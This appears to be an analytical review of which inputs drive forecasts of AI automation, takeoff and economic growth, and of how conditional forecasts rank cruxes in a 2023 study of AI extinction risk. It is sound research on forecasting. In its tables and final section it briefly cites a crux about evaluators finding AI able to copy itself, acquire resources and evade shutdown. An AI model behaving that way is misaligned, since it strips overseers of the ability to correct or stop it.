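2. Extend this trend to the time horizon that AC needs. This gives the effective compute that AC requires.
3. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve matches today's uplift and reaches 100% at the AC requirement.
4. Combine human and AI coding with the computation available for experiments, and multiply the result by research taste. This gives the total research effort.
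5. Use the research effort to calculate how quickly software efficiency improves. Multiply efficiency by training computation to get the new level of effective compute, and return to step 3.

The feedback from AI to AI research is weak at first. With Lifland's settings, AI sped up software research by a factor of only 1.1 when the model came out. One reason is that extra coders get in each other's way, so quadrupling coding labour only doubles the speed of coding. Another is that experiments need computation as well as code. The group's previous model had given this feedback a much larger effect. The forecast date for a similar coding milestone moved five years later, and correcting the feedback accounted for about two of those years.

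### What moves the Automated Coder date

In Kwa's summary, the AC date is very sensitive to three inputs: how the difficulty of doubling the time horizon changes, how long a doubling takes now, and what time horizon AC requires. The change in difficulty could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why this parameter has such a large effect. Suppose a time horizon of three years is 14 doublings away, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. Kokotajlo originally set the requirement for AC at three years, while Lifland set it at about 125 years, which requires another 5.4 doublings.

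| Each doubling compared with the last | Time until a 3-year horizon | Time until a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quicker | 3.5 years | 4.0 years |
| Equally quick | 6.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 10% slower | 12.8 years | 24.5 years |

The 10% change compounds, so if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the 14th takes about three and a half times as long as the first. The two inputs also interact strongly. Changing the requirement from 3 to 125 years shifts the forecast by about six months if doublings get quicker and by nearly 12 years if they get slower. An analyst who varied the requirement while assuming that doublings get quicker would conclude that it hardly matters.

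How far the forecast moves in the real model also depends on the other settings. When Kokotajlo switched from accelerating doublings to doublings that each take the same time, the forecast date for AC moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which matched the recent trend, the forecast was 2030 even without acceleration.

All three inputs affect the model through a single number, the effective compute that AC requires. In a test from the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* discussion, making the doublings accelerate less delayed AC to January 2040, and superintelligence followed four years and two months later. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave AC in December 2039 and the same gap before superintelligence. The three inputs at the top of the ranking are therefore parts of one uncertainty, which also ranked first in Davidson's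 model. The developers mention that Bio Anchors could be used instead of time horizons to estimate the compute requirement.

Kokotajlo argues that doublings will accelerate because AI will eventually outperform humans on coding tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. One commenter objected that this is a fact about the measure and gives no reason to expect useful capabilities sooner. A student's ratio of right answers to wrong ones also goes to infinity as the score approaches 100%, even if the student learns at a steady pace. If the time horizon behaves like this ratio, learning that it will shoot upwards shouldn't make us expect AC much sooner.

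The developers replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace a coding staff. This is reasonable only if the required horizon suits the assumed shape of the trend. Kokotajlo similarly argues in the AI Futures Project's post that anyone who switches to an exponential trend has to interpret time horizons differently, so the requirement for AC should perhaps change too. The swing from 2028 to 2049 comes from changing the trend but not the requirement, and that combination may not be a view anyone would hold.

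Changes to these inputs have also moved the group's forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. Mainly because of these two changes and the new data behind them, Kokotajlo's median date for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut the doubling time estimate to 4.5 months and moved the median to mid-2030. The group revised its forecasts again in August and November 2026, so the dates in this section matter less than the differences between them.

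### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa built the METR model in about 15 hours in February 2026, partly to find out whether a forecast could do without time horizons. It has two main equations. One describes how quickly software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when f is one half, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly progress responds to labour and computing power, respectively. β sets how quickly research gets harder as software improves.

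The other equation gives the share of tasks that AI has automated:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount of it at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. Kwa gives a range for 1/v, where a higher value means slower automation. Automation never quite reaches 100% in this model, so Kwa forecasts the date of 99% automation.

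| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Software improvement in January 2026 | 5 times per year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Overall returns to research inputs, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns to software research, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers, L | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
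| Computing power, C | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Of the inputs that Kwa tested, β and 1/v have large effects on this date, and the rest have modest effects.

The equations show why 1/v matters much more than the current level of automation. At the growth rates of early 2026, effective compute rises 13-fold each year (2.6 × 5). If that pace continued, and AI had already automated 37.5% of tasks, reaching 99% would take about three years with 1/v at 1.5 and more than eight years with 1/v at 4.2. By comparison, with 1/v in the middle of its range, starting from 25% automation instead of 50% adds only about 15 months.

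β matters because software improves so much over the forecast. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient, the same research effort produces percentage gains at about an eighth of the original rate if β is 0.3, and at a thousandth of it if β is 1. Automation and extra computing power have to make up the difference.

Labour's share of research has little effect in the model, even though the model is about automating labour. Kwa attributes this to labour and computing power both growing quickly, so that progress continues whichever of them counts for more.

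A rough calculation with Kwa's assumptions supports this. By mid-2032, the number of researchers has grown about 11-fold and computing power about 190-fold. If AI has by then automated 99% of tasks, up from 37.5%, concentrating researchers on the remaining tasks multiplies the number per task by another 62, for a total increase of nearly 700-fold. If α + ζ is 0.9, the combined research input rises about 130-fold when labour's share is 0.12 and 170-fold when it is 0.35, so nearly tripling labour's share adds only about a third to the input.

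Labour's share ranks low only if computing power keeps growing. If computing power stayed at its 2026 level, the same increase in labour would raise the research input about 2-fold with the low share and 8-fold with the high one.

### Comparing the rankings

| | Davidson | AI Futures Model | Kwa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Time from 20% to 100% automation | Date of AC | Date of 99% automation of AI research |
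| Leading inputs | Training requirement, effective FLOP gap | Change in doubling difficulty, current doubling time, time horizon needed for AC | Diminishing returns (β), slowness of automation (1/v) |
| Other inputs during the test | Fixed | Fixed | Drawn at random |

In all three models, the amount of effective compute needed to automate the work is very uncertain. Kwa's model has no explicit training requirement, but its ranges for 1/v and current automation imply that effective compute has to grow by 3 to 10 orders of magnitude to reach 99% automation. This uncertainty probably reflects real ignorance about AI, since it remained when the method changed from brains to time horizons and then to uplift. However, the three models are not independent evidence, because the later ones build on the earlier ones.

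The top-ranked parameter of the AI Futures Model does not appear in Kwa's model, which does not use time horizons, so its rank was partly an artefact of that measure. But Kwa makes a similar assumption by holding v constant, so that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of automation, f / (1 − f), by the same factor all the way to 99%. If the last tasks are much harder to automate than the early ones, this assumption fails in the same way as the assumption that time horizons will keep doubling equally quickly. Kwa's sensitivity analysis does not test this possibility, because the model does not allow v to change as automation progresses.

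The high rank of diminishing returns is less certain. The AI Futures Model contains an almost identical equation for software progress, yet β is not among the inputs that matter most for AC. Kwa's choice of range may explain part of the difference. That model's published formulas imply a median β of about 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, although the two models measure research effort differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. If Kwa had used a narrow range around 0.3, β would have ranked lower. The closely related input for software returns came fourth on Davidson's list, which offers some support for β's importance.

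None of these analyses gives variance shares. Davidson's ranking and the 2028–2049 result both come from changing one input at a time, so they depend on the baseline values of the other inputs. Kwa's method is better because it covers many baselines. For each value of an input, Kwa drew the other inputs from their ranges and plotted the median date, which is close to the first step in calculating a first-order Sobol index.

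Kwa's curves still don't show how the inputs interact. The median date is only about 2034 when β is 0.9, and it passes 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both strong diminishing returns and slow automation. The chance of a date that late therefore depends on how often the two occur together. The model samples them independently, but they could easily be correlated.

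Total indices would measure the interactions. For a model with eight inputs and 2,000 sampled rows, computing them would take 20,000 runs, which is easy for equations this simple. Getting defensible ranges and correlations is harder, and a formal panel could help with that.

### Would uplift data give narrower ranges?

Kwa argues in the METR note that the time horizon is too poorly defined to show whether doublings are getting easier, and that even rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower ranges. Lifland was sceptical, and the two discussed it online.

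Kwa's argument depends on the change in uplift over time. If AI makes a company's staff 1.6 times as productive, the simple model implies that it has automated 37.5% of their tasks (1 − 1/1.6). Suppose this was true at the start of 2026, and that the share was at most 20% a year earlier. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks then rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6 in one year, a factor of at least 2.4. If it kept growing 2.4-fold each year, automation would reach 95% in about four years. Kwa allowed for slower growth in computing power and still concluded that dates as late as 2049 looked unlikely.

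Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or the curve it follows. Uplift data might be as good as time horizons or slightly better, but Lifland doubted they would be much better without more measurements.

Kwa's own numbers support Lifland's caution. The figure of 1.6 was out of date, and the AI Futures Project's actual median was 1.8. That correction alone shortens the wait for 95% automation from four years to less than three. If the share automated was 20% in early 2025 and within Kwa's range of 25% to 50% in early 2026, the wait is between 2 and 14 years, which is a wide range even if Kwa is right that the latest dates are unlikely.

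Better data could change this, and both agreed that uplift might become the better guide by the end of 2026. The estimates from that August were still far apart. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 for coding uplift would mean that AI had automated about 4% of the work, while the Anthropic staff average of 4 would mean 75%. Staff surveys are also weak evidence, because an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

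One accurate measurement would not be enough either, because Kwa's forecast depends much more on how quickly automation is rising than on its current level. Kokotajlo, who also considers uplift a better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, wants a high-quality study every six months.

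## Which inputs dominate models of takeoff and economic growth

Models of takeoff and economic growth forecast how fast AI will improve, and how much the economy will grow, once AI has taken over AI research. Few of these models come with a calculated ranking of their inputs, so readers usually have to use the equations and a handful of test runs to work out which inputs matter.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

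Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start with an AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant, so all further progress comes from software. Better software provides more research labour, which improves the software further.

| Main input | Low | Median | High |
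|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of efficiency, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The range for the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates for AI progress as a whole ran from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. Two other methods gave 15 and 21. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a cautious median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

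The second input, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Data on image-recognition software gave an estimate of 1.4, which Davidson and Houlden then adjusted in several steps, each a judgement. They doubled it because better training methods also make AI more capable, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then cut it in three steps to 1.2 to allow for fixed computing power and for improvements getting harder to find.

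The distance to the limits is the least certain input. It combines a comparison between AI training and human learning with guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

In the model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel and has a median of 0.3. The exponent is negative when r is above 1, so each doubling is quicker than the last, and positive when r is below 1, so each is slower. This means r alone determines whether progress accelerates or fades, while the initial speed-up only multiplies the pace.

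The next table shows how long 24 doublings would take if p is 0.3 and efficiency has no limit. At the recent rate of one doubling every three months, they would take six years. Davidson and Houlden count those six years of software progress as three years of total AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to software.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
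| 2 times | 610 years | 25 months | 10 months |
| 8 times | 150 years | 6 months | 2.6 months |
| 32 times | 38 years | 1.6 months | 3 weeks |

The limit makes all of these times longer. In the full model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, so progress in the median case speeds up at first and then slows.

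Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. This follows directly from their distribution for r, which is uniform on a log scale and has 58% of its probability above 1. The next table shows their results for the size of the takeoff beside a simple check that assumes progress stays at the pace set by the initial speed-up.

| Outcome | Published probability | If the pace stayed constant |
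|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The range for the initial speed-up alone reproduces the published one-year probabilities almost exactly, because runs that accelerate and runs that fade roughly cancel out over a full year. The feedback matters much more for the four-month outcomes. Studying r would therefore help show whether a takeoff will feed on itself, but the headline forecast of three years' progress in one year depends at least as much on the initial speed-up.

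In a variant where AI gradually takes over research, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think this is because that variant uses a higher r and a more distant limit.

### A calculated ranking for takeoff

Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in an AI's quality into an equivalent number of extra copies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this kind of conversion because it implies that enough first-year students could outdo a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli's model separates capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

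Each has its own return to research effort:

Efficiency return = λη / β

Capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The parameter η measures how quickly efficiency rises as the technology improves, and μ measures how quickly the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. λ measures how well extra research effort turns into progress, β how quickly ideas get harder to find, and σ how easily one research task can substitute for another. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to efficiency and to capability both exceed 1, because the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from efficiency alone, while greater capability alone spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more tasks.

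Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulated draws. Learning only the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether this happens, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

If the inputs are independent and these figures are shares of variance, the remaining 31% comes from interaction between efficiency and the other inputs, and the total index for efficiency is 76%. A large interaction is expected when two conditions must both hold. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to sustained acceleration, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

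Efficiency ranks first partly because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten, so better measurement could change the ranking as well as the forecast. The ranking also leaves out computing power for experiments, because Tadepalli models only the computing power that runs AI researchers. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way, but Davidson and Houlden assume that enough research labour can always make up for scarce experiments. That assumption may matter more than any of their input ranges.

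### GATE and its stress tests

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI development to the whole economy. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. AI workers raise output, and part of that output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

Two settings affect the results especially directly. One is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do some tasks and AI that can do all of them, which was also second on Davidson's 2023 list. The other is the substitution parameter, which determines how much the tasks still done by humans limit production. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets this parameter to −0.65 and allows values from −5 to −0.2.

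That range is very wide. Suppose AI did a third of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and people did the same work as before on the rest. The economy's combined labour input would rise by 8% with the parameter at −5, by 87% at −0.65, and more than sevenfold at −0.2.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks and passes 30% when AI has automated 50% to 70%. Making the bottlenecks between tasks much stronger usually did not prevent a large acceleration. A separate test combined three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers cannot move to new tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated and exceeded 30% around full automation.

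These tests are less demanding than they look, because *GATE* assumes that full automation eventually happens and that AI can do physical work without robots. Investors in the model may doubt that AI can automate everything, but they are always wrong. The three brakes therefore don't test what would happen if automation stopped at 30% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the size of the largest announced project. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the numerical predictions are much less reliable than the general patterns, and that some odd results may be errors in the optimisation.

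### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, compares three sets of assumptions about the US economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the table, "reach" is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, and "use" is how often people or firms do those tasks with AI.

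| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use in 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
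| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point. The extreme scenario's 15.4% is far above the 3.3% that the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected from rapid AI progress.

The first three inputs account for most of the difference in productivity, because the gain from AI is roughly their product:

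Productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × reach × use × gain per task

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the gain per task is measured in natural logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in the three scenarios). The product is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Reach contributes a factor of 2.5, use a factor of 3 and the gain per task a factor of 2.7, so no single assumption accounts for most of the difference.

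The ranking is different in the public's answers. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults about the same quantities. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.20 to 0.59 for reach, from 0.22 to 0.61 for use, and from 0.09 to 1.02 for the gain per task. If the three were independent and their distributions had similar shapes on a log scale, the gain per task would account for nearly three-quarters of the variance in the log of their product. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

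Which input matters most also depends on the outcome being forecast. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with capital supplied much less or much more readily than they had assumed. GDP ended up between 21% and 43% above the no-AI path, always well above its level in the substantial scenario, while the average wage ranged from 9% below that path to 30% above it. When they varied how flexible wages were, unemployment among cognitive workers ranged from 2.6% to 24%, but GDP only ranged from 29% to 37% above the path. Forecasting output calls for studying AI's reach, use and gains, and forecasting wages also requires knowing how quickly the economy can add data centres and other capital.

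### Three assumptions behind the published forecasts

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade. The forecasts range from 0.1% to 30%. The article traces this range to three assumptions and proposes observations to test each.

| Assumption in dispute | Evidence for low growth | Evidence for high growth |
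|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can learn tasks that depend on context and are hard to check | Pay falls for copywriters but holds up for nurses, teachers and tradespeople | Pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain |
| Whether institutions will let firms use what AI can do | Adoption stalls where regulation, licensing and liability are strict | Adoption speeds up in regulated sectors such as health care |
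| Whether AI can automate innovation | Research productivity keeps declining | Patents per research dollar and success rates in clinical trials rise, and discoveries grow with computing power instead of staff |

Only the first dispute is purely about AI, so this account gives economics a larger role than Cunningham did. AI Frontiers also understates the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and one by Korinek. It describes them as 25-fold apart, but Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years and Korinek's 18% is for a single year, so the annual gap is more than 200-fold.

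A more serious problem with the test based on pay is that, whether growth is 15% or almost zero, copywriters' pay could fall while electricians' pay holds steady or rises. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay in cognitive occupations falls 11.5% below the no-AI path, while pay in all other occupations, including the skilled trades, rises 34% above it. To distinguish fast growth from almost none, an observer would also need to know how many occupations are affected and how total output is changing.

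Low AI adoption in early 2026 is consistent with all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which differ little until 2027. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the low forecasts, partly because fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI, but the high forecasts are about later years.

### Substitution, bottlenecks and adoption

The models assume similar elasticities of substitution between tasks. An elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of one task holds back the rest. *GATE*'s default is equivalent to 0.61, Tadepalli uses 0.61 for research tasks, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. The models' very different results must therefore come mostly from other differences between them.

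The elasticity of substitution matters little for forecasts of moderate improvements by 2030, but a lot for forecasts in which AI labour becomes almost free. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work that people did before and roughly doubles productivity on it. The productivity formula of Korinek and colleagues then gives a gain of about 12% with an elasticity of 0.2 and 14% with an elasticity of 0.8. If AI did the same work at no cost, the gain would be 28% with the lower elasticity and 170% with the higher one.

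The models differ more in their bottlenecks. In the Anthropic Institute's framework, AI does only cognitive work, and physical tasks hold back research. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds just 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge leaving out some of the feedback between research and automation, so a takeoff could enter their model only through higher values for reach or for the gain per task. In *GATE*, more computing power eventually removes every task bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden model the feedback directly but say nothing about output, so their results are not growth forecasts.

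Only Korinek and colleagues make adoption a separate input. In their extreme scenario, lowering adoption alone from 60% to 20% would cut the productivity gain from about 13% to 4%. Davidson and Houlden can reasonably ignore adoption across the economy because the AI they model works inside the company that built it. They do assume, however, that the company never pauses for safety or legal checks. The omission matters more in *GATE*, where firms use AI without the delays from regulation and reorganisation that sceptics emphasise.

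### Which rankings are calculated

Among these works, only Tadepalli's calculates a ranking for takeoff. For the economy, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports Sobol indices for eight inputs. Wealth inequality depends mainly on how much investment returns vary between people and how long those differences last. The government's net worth depends almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution (total index about 1). Only the largest differences between indices are reliable, because the simulation used just 64 sampled rows and some of the smaller indices came out negative, which is impossible for a true index.

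The other conclusions have weaker support. The role of r in Davidson and Houlden's model follows from its equations, but their charts change one input at a time and do not show r's share of the variance. Potlogea and Ho infer from a few reruns that bottlenecks matter less than expected. Korinek and colleagues chose the assumptions that separate their scenarios but did not rank those assumptions. AI Frontiers identifies its three assumptions by reading other people's forecasts and does not calculate how much of the range each one explains.

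## How conditional forecasts identify the questions that matter most

Conditional forecasts don't require a model, whereas a sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs built into one. An expert gives the probability of an outcome, then says what that probability would be if the answer to another question were yes, and if it were no. If the answer would change the forecast substantially, the question is a crux. Researchers have mostly used this method to study the risk that AI destroys humanity, but it works for any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether AC arrives by 2030.

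### Checking that the probabilities agree

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. The crux is whether an AI passes a test for dangerous abilities by 2030, and she gives that even odds. Her risk estimate would rise to 15% if the AI passes and fall to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers fit together because her overall estimate has to equal the weighted average of the two conditional ones:

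P(outcome) = P(yes) × P(outcome | yes) + P(no) × P(outcome | no)

If Ruth had said 30% instead of 15%, the "yes" case alone would contribute 15 percentage points, more than her overall forecast of 10%. Her estimate for the "no" case would then have to be −10%, which is impossible, so at least one of her numbers would be wrong.

Any three of the four numbers determine the fourth. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), therefore asked for three and calculated the probability for the "no" case. They dropped 13 of their 647 sets of forecasts, six because the answers implied an impossible probability that the participant did not fix, and seven because they implied exactly 0% or 100%, which the researchers took for mistakes. Asking for all four numbers would catch more errors, because three careless answers often imply a fourth that is possible but not what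 the expert believes.

### Scoring a question

To score Ruth's crux, we count the catastrophe as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of this outcome is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Learning the answer would move her estimate up or down by 0.05, so the expected squared change is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is 2.8% of the variance.

This 2.8% is the crux's first-order Sobol index, because the average of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is its probability. By the law of total variance, the rest of the variance remains on average, at 0.0875. It would be 0.1275 after a yes and 0.0475 after a no.

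Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms instead of squares, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their measure builds on the log score, which rewards forecasters with the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the correct probability is q, someone who switches to q from p can expect to gain

K(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

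The value of information is the gain that a forecaster expects from learning the answer:

VOI = P(yes) × K(P(outcome | yes), P(outcome)) + P(no) × K(P(outcome | no), P(outcome))

With base-10 logarithms, which match the published examples, Ruth's crux has a value of 0.0063. The maximum value, from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, is 0.141, so the crux provides 4.5% of it. Despite its name, this score measures only how much the answer would change a belief, not whether it would improve anyone's decision.

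The choice of scale can change a ranking. Suppose a second crux has only a 1% chance of a yes, but a yes would raise Ruth's estimate from 10% to 60%. Its variance share is also 2.8%, but it provides only 2.4% of the maximum on the log scale. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately, since an unlikely event can be very alarming and still get a low score.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

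In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. FRI ran one over eight weeks in April and May 2023, after a forecasting tournament had left AI experts and superforecasters far apart on the risk from AI.

FRI recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

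The forecasting question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year.

The participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The researchers turned 33 of about 250 ideas into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

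The groups barely converged. The sceptics' median risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the public and political reaction to AI that spring rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's main arguments well.

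Scholars often don't clearly change their beliefs after working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

### Which answers would be most informative

The next table gives median scores for some of the questions. The two middle columns show value of information as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how much of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant should be removed by the answer to each question. A minus sign means the answer should add to the disagreement.

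| Question, resolving by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers say their risk estimates have halved | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
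| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Superforecasters think technology that could cause human extinction is 90% likely by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 0.29% | 0.00% | −1.64% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
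| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from hearing that people it already trusts had changed their minds. That makes sense, because those people would presumably have had a good reason. But the question doesn't specify the reason, so it gives researchers nothing to study.

Participants who worried more about AI did not always expect it to be more capable. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of the mathematics problems by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave it 10%. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk from whether AI succeeded.

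Each participant also had a personal best question. For the median concerned participant, it was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and for the median sceptic 9.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate both scores with invented forecasters, whose numbers give a different result on the variance scale:

| | Risk now | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of maximum, log scale | Share of variance |
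|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | about 5% | 4.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | about 9.5% | 1.4% |

The sceptic's question looks nearly twice as good as the other on the log scale but less than a third as good on the variance scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's public code and data, includes the individual forecasts, so anyone can recompute the rankings on the variance scale. The personal bests are probably too high on either scale, because the highest of 37 rough estimates is often an overestimate by chance.

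With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of questions is noise. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed at the top. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws, but the order of most of their other questions was largely due to chance.

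### Which answers would narrow the disagreement

To measure disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues add up what each of two people would gain on the log score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. For probabilities a and b, this simplifies to

D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The "value of discrimination" is the expected drop in D once the answer is known:

VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

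Here w is the pair's combined probability of a yes, computed from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means the pair should end up closer together.

Learning the answer to an ideal crux would remove almost all of the disagreement between two forecasters. In a hypothetical example, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so learning the answer would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

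No question in the study came close. The best was whether METR, or a group like it, will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One version or another of this question was the top crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair with the median score, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts:

| | Now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they do not |
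|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| D | 0.493 | 0.698 | 0.400 |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to 22%. The expected D is then about 0.466, or 5% less than now. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The published figure of 21.48 seems to apply the percentage from the log scale to the gap in points.)

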